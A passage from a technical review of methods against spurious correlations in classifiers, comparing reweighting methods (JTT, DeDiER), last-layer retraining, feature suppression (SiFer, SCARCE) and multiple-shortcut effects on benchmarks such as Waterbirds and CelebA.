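w = (biased network's loss) / (biased network's loss + own loss).

An example with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and a conflicting example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75.

The method does not use group labels in training, but it assumes that the easy feature is the spurious one. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, it did worse than ERM when colour was the core feature.

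### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure, usually called JTT:

1. Train a network with ERM, and stop before it fits all the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network with ERM on a dataset that contains each of these examples λ times and every other example once.

If the first network misclassifies 30 of 1,000 examples and λ is 50, those 30 count as 1,500 examples, while the other 970 still count once each. The misclassified examples' share of the total weight rises from 3% to 61%.

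Liu and colleagues used the group labels of Waterbirds to check which images the first network got wrong. Their figures imply an error set of about 257 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and roughly 69 of the 184 landbirds on water. More than half of the set, about 136 images, showed waterbirds on water, which do not conflict with the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class.

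Removing these extra images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, whereas replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group left it at 86%. JTT's success on Waterbirds therefore comes partly from balancing the classes, which can be done without finding the model's mistakes. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which class balancing followed by ERM also improved group robustness.

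JTT depends on stopping the first network at the right time. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when that network trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and lower outside this range. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and λ using a validation set with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. So these methods do without group labels only in the training set. The validation set can be small, though. JTT did as well with 119 labelled validation images as with the full set of about 1,200, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0% with about 60.

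Even good tuning cannot help if the first network's mistakes are uninformative, as Qiu and colleagues found when the spurious and core features were about equally complex.

### Early readouts

The layer a method takes the mistakes from also matters. In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) attach a small classifier to an early layer and call its predictions "early readouts". Their method, DeDiER, is the reweighting method from the 2024 article by Tiwari and Shenoy. It uses the same kind of auxiliary network as the feature sieve but does not erase anything.

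DeDiER applies to distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. After each epoch, it trains the auxiliary network on the student's early representation and recalculates the weights. An example that the auxiliary network classifies correctly has a weight of 1. For a mistake, the weight is

w = exp(β · m^α),

where m is the gap between the two highest predicted probabilities and α and β are settings. The weight multiplies the loss for matching the teacher on that example.

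The tuned formula hardly distinguishes confident mistakes from less confident ones, although it is meant to give confident mistakes the most weight. With the Waterbirds settings, α = 0.05 and β = 4, a mistake with a gap of 0.9 has a weight of 53 and one with a gap of 0.1 has a weight of 35. Raising α to 0.5 changes these weights to 44 and 3.5, but worst-group accuracy only fell from 90.3% to 89.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which examples the early layer gets wrong.

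The choice of layer clearly matters here. After one epoch on Waterbirds, readouts from the early layers misclassified nearly all the conflicting images, while the error at the final layer had already dropped sharply. The finished students followed the same pattern, with worst-group accuracy falling as the readout moved deeper, and readouts from the first three stages gave better results than one from the fourth and final stage. Tuning selected the first stage for Waterbirds, CelebA and a dataset of toxic online comments, and the second for MultiNLI.

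By the end of training on Waterbirds, the average weight was 49 for waterbirds on land, 39 for landbirds on water, 11 for waterbirds on water and 3 for landbirds on land. (The published table swaps some of the group names, but the group sizes make clear which weights belong to which group.) Images whose background conflicts with the bird type therefore carried about 31% of the total weight, although they make up 5% of the data.

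The student reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy, close to its teacher's 91.4%. However, the teacher was trained with Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image. A student trained with ERM reached 33.8%. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher raised this to 84.9%, and reweighting added about five more points.

DeDiER's frequent updates are surprising given JTT's results. When Liu and colleagues recalculated JTT's error set every 10 or 20 epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% and 72.1%. The methods likely differ because JTT uses the final output, where the mistakes change as the network corrects them. At DeDiER's early layer, the error rate on conflicting images stayed high throughout training, so the weights kept favouring the same groups.

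### Recent methods for inferring groups

Newer methods try to infer the groups. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a network to predict groups from a small labelled sample and then runs Group DRO on the predictions. Other methods use no group labels for this step. GEORGE clusters the representations of an ERM network, and XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for each network's confident mistakes on the half it wasn't trained on.

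Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build the inferred groups into the classifier. Their neural classification tree starts with one output per class. After a round of training, it splits each class into an "easy" node for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" node for the rest. The next round trains one output per node, and further splits can follow. The tree assigns a new image to the class of the highest-scoring node. It stops splitting when accuracy on the worst inferred group declines, so even this decision requires no group labels.

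Hard nodes contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. Garg and colleagues say the resulting worst-group accuracy matches or approaches that of the best methods. The method also lets the user see which inferred group each image falls into.

They also derive how many of a network's mistakes should be conflicting examples. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction ρ of the examples, and the network predicts from that feature except in a small fraction ε of cases. The conflicting share of the mistakes is then

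(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. The corresponding share in JTT's error set was only about 46%, because the network also misclassified many waterbirds on water.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem for this approach. If 5% of the Waterbirds training images whose background matches the bird were mislabelled, that would be about 228 images, nearly as many as the 240 whose background conflicts with the bird. The predictions of a network that relies on the background would differ from the labels in both groups, so a method that gives extra weight to mistakes would upweight both.

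*Optimal Transport Reweighting* (Jo et al.) proposes POTER, which reweights training images without using a model's mistakes. It needs a small validation set with group labels, from which it builds a reference distribution that favours the conflicting groups. Within each class, it calculates the minimum cost of transforming the training distribution into the reference distribution, where the cost depends on distances between pretrained representations. This gives each training image a score f, which measures how much the cost would rise if that image counted for more. The image's weight is proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are.

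A mislabelled image usually lies far from the reference images of its labelled class, so it gets a high score and a low weight. The final step is one ordinary training run with these weights. Jo and colleagues report that the method substantially outperforms earlier ones when labels are noisy, including when the errors are concentrated in the small groups.

### Training data without conflicting examples

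Reweighting cannot separate a spurious feature from the core feature if the spurious feature agrees with the label on every training example, because the weights only multiply the losses of those examples. Suppose every waterbird in the training set appears on water and every landbird on land. A rule that uses only the bird and a rule that uses only the background then give the same answer for every training image, so they have the same weighted loss for any choice of weights.

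Each method therefore fails. Group DRO has two empty groups. In the formula of Garg and colleagues, setting ρ to 1 means that none of the mistakes are conflicting examples, so JTT has nothing useful to copy. Reweighting might still help a little on real photographs, because the background may be faint in some of them and giving those more weight could favour the bird, but they provide a much weaker signal than a photograph of a waterbird in a forest.

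Suppression does not face this limit, because it changes the loss or the representation and so can favour one of two rules that fit the training data equally well. SiFer did this on the coloured digits, but only with settings tuned on validation images with random colours. The proof by Lin and colleagues implies that identifying the spurious feature still requires information beyond the training data.

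A related limit affects groups that are present in training but look different when the model is used. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) rearranged CelebA so that none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the standard data. Their own method reached 72.1%. It combines Group DRO with small shifts of each example's representation in the direction that increases the loss, and allows larger shifts for smaller groups. These shifts vary the examples in an existing group, and the experiment gives no evidence that they could make up for a group missing from training.

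### How few conflicting examples are enough

Nam and colleagues varied the share of conflicting examples in two ten-class datasets, one of coloured digits and one of CIFAR-10 photographs in which the type of image corruption is correlated with the object. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets.

| Conflicting share | Digits: ERM | Digits: Learning from Failure | Digits: Group DRO | Objects: ERM | Objects: Learning from Failure | Objects: Group DRO |
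|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

Networks trained without the correlation reached 96.4% on the digits and 80.0% on the objects. In a training set of 60,000 digits, 0.5% is 300 images. With those images, Learning from Failure raised accuracy by 28 points but remained 33 points below the network trained without the correlation. On the objects, it remained far below the corresponding network even at 5%.

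Waterbirds has fewer conflicting images, 240 in total and only 56 in the smallest group, yet Group DRO exceeds 90% worst-group accuracy on it, probably because the network was pretrained on ImageNet. A pretrained network can already recognise many features of birds, so it needs the conflicting images only to learn which features to use. A network that starts from random weights may also have to learn the core feature from them. A few dozen conflicting examples per group can therefore be enough with pretraining, while several hundred may be too few without it.

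### Retraining only the last layer

This explanation suggests that a network may already contain the core feature and simply give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the idea and turned it into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze everything except the last linear layer.
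3. Collect a small set of examples that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression.

Suppose the frozen representation has one unit for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for "water" and −1 for "land". If ERM gives them weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background does not predict the label, so the new layer gives the background unit a weight near zero. The waterbird then has a positive score on either background.

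DFR can work only if the network's representation encodes the bird. To check whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
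| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without conflicting images did badly on normal backgrounds, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. This is compatible with the limit on reweighting, because DFR's balanced set contains conflicting examples that the training set lacked.

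ImageNet pretraining might have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. Each image stacked an easy digit, zero or one, on a harder image from one of two classes. The three datasets used sevens and nines, coats and dresses, and cars and trucks as the harder images, the last being essentially CIFAR-MNIST. When the digit agreed with the label in all training images, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. A new logistic regression on the final layer's representation still recovered the harder feature with high accuracy for the sevens and nines and for the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

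When the digit agreed with the label in only 99% of the training images, the harder feature was almost fully recoverable in all three datasets, including cars and trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class, so if each photograph appeared once, at most about 100 conflicting images were enough for this recovery.

DFR needs a balanced set with examples of every group, so someone must know the spurious feature. It also works better with held-out examples than with reused training data, probably because a network that has memorised its rare training examples already classifies them correctly, leaving little for the last layer to correct. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) avoids the need for extra data by training the lower layers on one part of the training set and the classifier on the other. Penalising large weights in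 the new layer can also make it miss a faint core feature, as happened with the regularised probes discussed earlier.

These results weaken the main argument for the feature sieve, which is that a network must lose its simple features before it can learn complex ones. In most of the datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, ERM had learned the core feature anyway, and fitting a new last layer was enough to make the network use it. Fitting that layer also takes much less compute than training with a sieve. Even on large ImageNet models, it took minutes on a single graphics processor.

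The exception is the car and truck data with complete agreement, where a method that changes the lower layers could help in principle. But SiFer gained very little on such data, and the validation images needed to tune it could be used for DFR instead. A sensible first step is therefore to fit a linear classifier to the ERM network's last representation, using balanced examples. If this classifier recovers the core feature, there is little reason to suppress anything in the earlier layers.

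## When suppression improves generalisation and when it does harm

Fitting a new last layer requires balanced examples, which are often unavailable. Suppression can help without them, but only under certain conditions. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account of these conditions, for graphs such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. It proposes SCARCE, which suppresses features without using class labels.

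### How shrinking a feature penalises its use

SCARCE first trains an encoder to turn each graph into a representation h from which a decoder can reconstruct the graph. It then adds an adversary, a small network that predicts the graph's environment from h, and alternates between training the encoder and the adversary, much as in SiFer. The encoder minimises the reconstruction loss plus β times a confusion loss, which is lowest when the adversary gives each of the K environments a probability of 1/K. The user uses class labels only afterwards, to fit a linear probe to the finished representation.

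Suppose the adversary is linear, with a weight matrix W. The gradient of the confusion loss with respect to h is Wᵀ(p − q), where p contains the predicted probabilities and q the uniform ones. This gradient lies entirely in the directions that the adversary uses, so a step along it leaves all other directions unchanged. Near uniform predictions, p − q is roughly proportional to how far h lies along the adversary's directions from the point where all environments look equally likely. A step of size α therefore multiplies that distance by about

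1 − αβs²/K,

where s measures how strongly the adversary uses the direction. With two environments and adversary logits of (2h, 0), s² is 2 and the factor is 1 − αβ. If αβ is 0.1, seven steps shrink the feature to about half its size.

To see what this does to the probe, take a representation with two coordinates, h₁ for the core feature and h₂ for the environment. Training has shrunk h₂ to εh₂, with ε between 0 and 1. The probe's output is

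w₁h₁ + w₂εh₂ + b,

and ridge regularisation adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to its loss. Now let v₂ = εw₂ be the weight on the original coordinate. The output becomes w₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + b, which is the output of a probe on the original representation. Since w₂ = v₂/ε, the penalty becomes

λw₁² + (λ/ε²)v₂².

With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, halving the environment feature is exactly equivalent to leaving it unchanged and raising its penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, while the penalty on the core feature stays at 0.1. The model can still use the environment feature under this larger penalty.

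### Help, no effect and harm in one model

Yao and colleagues work out the consequences for a simple regression problem. The core coordinate is the target plus independent noise. The environment coordinate is correlated with the target in training but unrelated to it when the model is in use, and the two directions are orthogonal. The table shows results from their formulas with λ = 0.1, a training correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 1 for the target, the noise and the environment coordinate. Errors are mean squared errors, so always predicting the target's average gives an error of 1.

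| ε | Penalty on environment feature | Weight on core feature | Weight on environment feature | Error if the correlation vanishes | Error if it persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Without shrinking, the probe does worse in deployment than a constant guess. Shrinking the environment feature to a tenth of its size brings the error close to 0.5, the lowest achievable with the core coordinate alone. In this model, every further reduction of ε helps when the correlation vanishes, but the same treatment nearly triples the error if the correlation persists.

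Shrinking a feature has no effect without regularisation. If λ is zero, λ/ε² is also zero, and the probe can compensate for a feature that training has halved by doubling its weight on it. As λ approaches zero in the model above, the two weights approach 0.16 and 0.76 whatever the value of ε.

Stopping training early can partly replace the penalty. Multiplying an input by ε also multiplies the gradient on its weight by ε. Because v₂ is that weight times ε, gradient descent changes v₂ at ε² times the usual speed. At ε = 0.5, the probe learns to use the feature at a quarter of the usual speed, but this advantage disappears if training continues to convergence.

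Shrinking does harm when the environment and core directions coincide. In an example with a single coordinate that contains both the target and noise, shrinking that coordinate to a tenth of its size raises the error from 0.67 to 0.86 at λ = 0.1. This harm also depends on regularisation, since an unpenalised probe would scale the coordinate back up.

In simulations with 10,000 training examples, suppression likewise helped most when the directions were orthogonal, helped less as they overlapped more, and hurt when they coincided. The benefit was negligible at λ = 10⁻⁶, largest at intermediate values, and smaller at very high values, where the penalty suppresses every feature anyway.

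### Results on graphs

GOOD-Motif is a benchmark of artificial graphs. Each graph contains a small motif, which determines the label, attached to a base graph whose distribution changes between environments. SCARCE reached 69.6% accuracy on the shifted test data, compared with 65.9% for the same encoder without the confusion loss. With three runs each, the difference is about two standard errors. Yao and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 70.1%, for a competitor, RGCL, whose results varied much more between runs, although they claim the best result among label-free methods for SCARCE.

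Shrinking used only part of what the representation contained. In a separate experiment with a different type of encoder, deep feature reweighting reached 90.7% on a representation trained only for reconstruction. It also reached 87.5% on an ERM network after 10 epochs, compared with 35.4% for the network's own last layer. In both cases the core feature was linearly available, but extracting it required balanced groups.

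The gain from confusion also changed with the probe's regularisation. It was 3.8 points at the strongest setting and zero at a moderate one, consistent with the ridge argument. However, it rose again to up to 2.4 points at the weakest settings, where the probe should have been able to undo the shrinking. Yao and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the encoder had already shrunk, but that does not explain why a weakly penalised probe did not scale them back up. The encoder had probably changed in ways other than simple rescaling.

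For all its probes on GOOD-Motif, the experiment scaled the coordinates using values calculated from the encoder without confusion. This matters for replication, because rescaling each new representation to unit variance could undo the shrinking before the probe is applied.

DrugOOD is a more realistic test, in which models predict the activity of molecules that differ from the training molecules in assay, structural scaffold or size. The training data have no usable environment labels, so Yao and colleagues clustered the molecules by another network's representations and treated the clusters as environments. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, expressed as a percentage. The table shows averages over six tasks.

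| Share of training labels given to the probe | Without confusion | Best competitor | SCARCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| 10% | 57.0 | 62.6 | 66.3 |
| 20% | 59.3 | 63.9 | 66.6 |

SCARCE had the highest score in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and label share. Its lead over the best competitor was largest with the fewest labels, when the probe needs the most regularisation. The exact figures need some caution because, for one task, the main results give SCARCE 69.5 at 5% of labels, while an appendix listing its best configurations gives a top score of 65.7, below a competitor's 67.1.

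### What carries over to the feature sieve

SiFer's forgetting loss has the same form as the confusion loss, so its gradient also lies in the directions that the auxiliary network uses. When that network's predictions are near uniform, the loss shrinks the representation along those directions and leaves it unchanged along the others. This may explain how SiFer can change what a network relies on without fully erasing any feature. It also suggests that weight decay and training time in the upper layers matter as much as the forgetting weight.

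SCARCE and SiFer differ mainly in their prediction targets. SCARCE's adversary predicts the environment, so it finds features that differ between environments. SiFer's auxiliary network predicts the class label, which the core feature also predicts. Once the auxiliary network can use the core feature, the two directions coincide and the sieve does harm. Only the auxiliary network's position and depth protect against this, and some of SiFer's tuned settings barely limited the depth.

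Suppressing features that predict the environment can also do harm. Like domain-adversarial training, SCARCE would shrink features that indicate disease if they helped to identify the hospital.

SCARCE's reconstruction loss provides some protection that SiFer lacks. Yao and colleagues prove that, when this loss is low enough, h must retain information about both the core feature and the environment. A classification loss does not guarantee this, because a model can minimise it using only a shortcut that predicts every training label. This may partly explain why SiFer removed the digit from CIFAR-MNIST but gained so little accuracy from the object.

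The mathematics applies only loosely to either method. The shrinking result assumes a fixed linear adversary and direct changes to h, whereas both methods keep retraining a non-linear network and change h through the weights of the layers below. The ridge result is exact for a linear probe, but the upper part of SiFer's network has several layers, and each could amplify a feature that forgetting has shrunk.

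### Accuracy lost by removing a spurious feature

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even if the core features remain intact and determine the answer exactly. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

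In their simplest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training point has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. A model without s puts a weight of 2 on z₁, so its squared weights sum to 4. A model with s can fit the point equally well with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, so its squared weights sum to 2.

Since s contains αz₂, the model with s in effect gives z₂ a weight of α, although z₂ was always zero in training. The correct weight is 2, and the model without s gives z₂ a weight of zero. In a new example where z₁ and z₂ are both 1, y is 4. The model without s predicts 2, while the model with s predicts 4 if α = 2 but 0 if α = −2.

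Removing the spurious feature s does harm when s relates to the target y similarly in directions missing from the training data and in directions that are present. This can happen even when the data are balanced so that s and y are unrelated, or when separate inputs determine s and y.

Khani and Liang found a similar effect in small neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled examples. In one experiment, the task was to predict whether the person in a CelebA portrait was wearing lipstick, with the earrings label as an additional input.

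| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point while accuracy on the worst group rose by 26, so someone who cares about the worst group would accept the loss. But the photographs still show the earrings, so the experiment removed only an extra input, not all information about the feature.

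The loss should decline as more data cover more directions, and it did on pairs of handwritten digits. Unlabelled data can also recover some of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the spurious input to label 50,000 further examples, then trained a model without that input on both the new and original labels. On CelebA, average accuracy returned to 83.2%, with 58.7% on the group with only earrings. On the digits, average accuracy recovered completely, but the minority group lost much of its gain.

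### Several shortcuts at once

Suppressing one shortcut can increase errors caused by another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that methods which reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others, and they proposed an ensemble of last layers as a remedy. They used ImageNet and UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with two groups of body types. In the UrbanCars training images, both the background and an object near the car usually match the body type. Alavi, who proposed the PEEL procedure for testing edits of suspected features, later saw the same effect with JTT. It closed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds, but accuracy on cars with an unusual object fell to 16.4 points below accuracy on ordinary test data.

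Suppressing one spurious feature may do harm because the model shifts weight to another. Khani and Liang illustrate this with a single training example in which the core feature z₁ and two spurious features all equal 1 and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1. In a corresponding CelebA experiment, removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy on people with only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%.

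Alavi shows that the same symptom can appear even if the weight on the remaining shortcut stays the same. He models a linear classifier trained on unlimited data, with binary features that are independent given the label. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p has strength log(p/(1 − p)), so a strength of 1 corresponds to 73% agreement and a strength of 2 to 88%. Randomising a shortcut in every training example, which Alavi calls covering it, reduces its strength to zero.

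If the core feature is right, the classifier's margin is the core feature's strength, plus the strengths of the uncovered shortcuts that match the label, minus the strengths of those that conflict with it. The answer is correct if the margin is positive. The table shows the margins for a core feature of strength 1 and two shortcuts, A and B, each of strength 2.

| Group | Nothing covered | B covered | A and B covered |
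|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Only A conflicts | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
| Only B conflicts | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Both conflict | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |

Covering B raises the lowest margin from −3 to −1, which is still an error. It also makes the classifier wrong on the group in which only A conflicts, because B no longer cancels A. The classifier is now right on two of the four groups, down from three. Covering A as well makes it right on all four.

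In general, covering a shortcut of strength s that matches the label makes the model misclassify a group exactly when that group's margin was positive but no greater than s. Covering a shortcut always raises the lowest margin, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall. It isn't always necessary to cover every shortcut. If the core feature had a strength of 3, covering either shortcut would be enough, because the core feature would outweigh the remaining one.

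Alavi tested the rule in three settings. The first (E1) was a simulation of the linear model itself, in which accuracy changed in the predicted direction in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. This mainly confirms the algebra. The predicted losses also depend heavily on editing every training example, since only 35% of them occurred when he edited half the examples.

The second experiment (E2) used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating as shortcuts. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. ERM reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the about 73% achievable from the animal alone.

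When only some shortcuts were covered, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when Alavi covered a shortcut that matched the label while an uncovered one conflicted with it. In an extension with eight shortcuts, covering four reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only uncovered shortcuts conflicted with the label, so learning to ignore some shortcuts did not protect against the others.

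Contrary to prediction, groups whose conflicting shortcuts were all covered already lost 8.5 points when more shortcuts were covered. In some photographs, the network misclassified the animal without the remaining shortcuts, which had led it to the right answer. Ordinary data would show the same loss if the shortcuts remained reliable in deployment.

E2 is also evidence that retraining only the last layer is not always enough. On the frozen ERM network, retraining the last layer with edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0%, and deep feature reweighting reached 43.6%. The network had never learned to represent the animals well, so its lower layers had to change. Reweighting the training images could not easily have changed them, because a set of 8,000 would contain on average only 0.05 images in which all four shortcuts conflict with the label.

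The effects were much smaller with a pretrained ResNet-50 on real photographs (E3). Alavi used the watermarked version of Waterbirds, in which the watermark matched the label in 90% of training images.

| Covered shortcuts | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not reported here | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not reported here | 85.8% |
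| Both | not reported here | not reported here | 98.2% |

Covering one shortcut lowered accuracy by four to six points on the group where the other shortcut conflicted with the label, but worst-group accuracy still rose by 19 to 27 points. Retraining only the last layer reached 95.7% here, presumably because the pretrained model already had good features for the birds.

### Faulty edits

An edit can also change the core feature but keep the old label, like the bird swaps that PEEL's audit rejected. Suppose the core feature is always right in the original images and a watermark with 90% agreement remains uncovered. If more than 10% of the edits are faulty, the core feature agrees with the training label less often than the watermark does, and the classifier follows the watermark when they conflict. For a core feature that is right with probability p, the largest tolerable share of faulty edits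 is

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). With p = 1 and the watermark uncovered, δ* is 10%. With both shortcuts covered, R is zero and δ* rises to 50%.

Alavi made those predictions for E3, and they were too optimistic. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits faulty reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Only 21% of the images in E3 belong to the smaller class, which also biases the classifier toward the larger one. Correcting for this imbalance lowers the two tolerances to 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy collapsed, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the result. In E2, accuracy declined gradually, with no clear threshold.

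When a model fits its training data perfectly, a single faulty edit can severely harm generalisation. This can happen if a shortcut that the edits don't cover matches the label in every training example, because the faulty edit then contradicts the core feature but not the shortcut. In one simulation, one such edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance of faulty edits.

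The same reasoning applies when a sieve or projection accidentally weakens the core feature. In the table of margins, any positive core strength is enough if both shortcuts are covered, but it must exceed 2 if one is uncovered. Damage to the core feature therefore matters most when suppression is incomplete.

### A guarantee for predictors that use few features

The results so far describe particular models and shifts. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a more general guarantee for rules that use at most k of n available features. With enough training examples, any such rule that fits all of them will, with high probability, have an error of at most ε on the test data. The number required is proportional to

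(d + k log n)/ε,

up to a logarithmic factor, where d measures how flexible the rules on any k features can be. The features used by either the learned rule or the correct one must have the same joint distribution in training and testing. All other features can change arbitrarily.

A model that fits the training data can fail on test data even if the correct rule's features have the same distribution in both. Suppose the correct rule copies x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in training. A rule that copies x₁ when x₂ is 0 and reverses it when x₂ is 1 also fits every training example. If x₂ is always 1 in the test data, this rule is always wrong, although the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

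A more general version allows the training and test distributions to differ. If every event with a test probability of at least ε had at least r times that probability in training, the required number of examples grows by a factor of about 1/r. We can illustrate this with Waterbirds by describing each image only by its bird type and background and testing on equal numbers from all four groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data and 25% of the test data, so a rule that uses the background has an r of about 0.05 and needs about 21 times as many examples. A rule that uses only the bird needs about twice as many, because waterbirds overall make up 23% of the training data and 50% of the test data.

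The sparsity guarantee gives a precise reason to suppress the background, but sparsity alone cannot identify the core feature if the background matches the bird in every training image. The guarantee also requires the core feature to look much the same in testing, which may not hold with a new camera or hospital. A version for directions, rather than individual input features, is closer to how networks represent information, but it also requires limits on how flexible the rules can be.

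As an illustration, Aaronson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on census data to predict whether people in California earn more than $50,000, then tested it on people in Texas. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights controlled how many of the 711 columns the model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Columns used, on average | California, held-out data | Texas |
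|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 100 columns. Using only eight columns discarded useful information, while using almost all of them lowered accuracy by more than nine points. The larger models also included columns whose distributions differed more between the states, which fits the theory. However, Aaronson and colleagues compared these distributions one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions, so they present the result only as an association. Held-out accuracy in California was almost the same with 102 columns as with 702, so it did not reveal the drop in Texas.

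## Choosing settings and checking that the feature was suppressed

Held-out data can be misleading for tuning a suppression method, as it was in the census experiment. Practitioners usually try many settings and keep the model with the highest accuracy on validation data. If the shortcut also works in that data, this favours models that use it.

### One method, two validation sets

BAR, the dataset of activities whose usual backgrounds change in the test set, has no validation set, so Tiwari and Shenoy tuned SiFer once on 20% of the test images and once on 20% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on the test set.

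| Method | Tuned on test images | Tuned on training images |
|---|---|---|
| SiFer | 72.1% | 65.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 63.0% | 48.2% |
| ERM | 51.9% | 35.3% |

Access to test images raised SiFer's score by about six points. ERM's gap of almost 17 points is harder to explain, because ERM has far fewer settings to tune. Tiwari and Shenoy don't say where the two ERM scores come from. The scores' standard deviations, 5.9 and 0.5 points, are so different that the scores may come from separate experiments. It is also unclear whether the 20% of test images used for tuning stayed in the final test.

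SiFer's 30-point lead over ERM in the last column is surprising, because none of the validation images there conflicts with the shortcut, so selecting by validation accuracy doesn't favour a model that ignores it. SiFer probably leads anyway because every combination of settings in its search includes forgetting steps, so tuning only had to reject the combinations that damaged ordinary accuracy.

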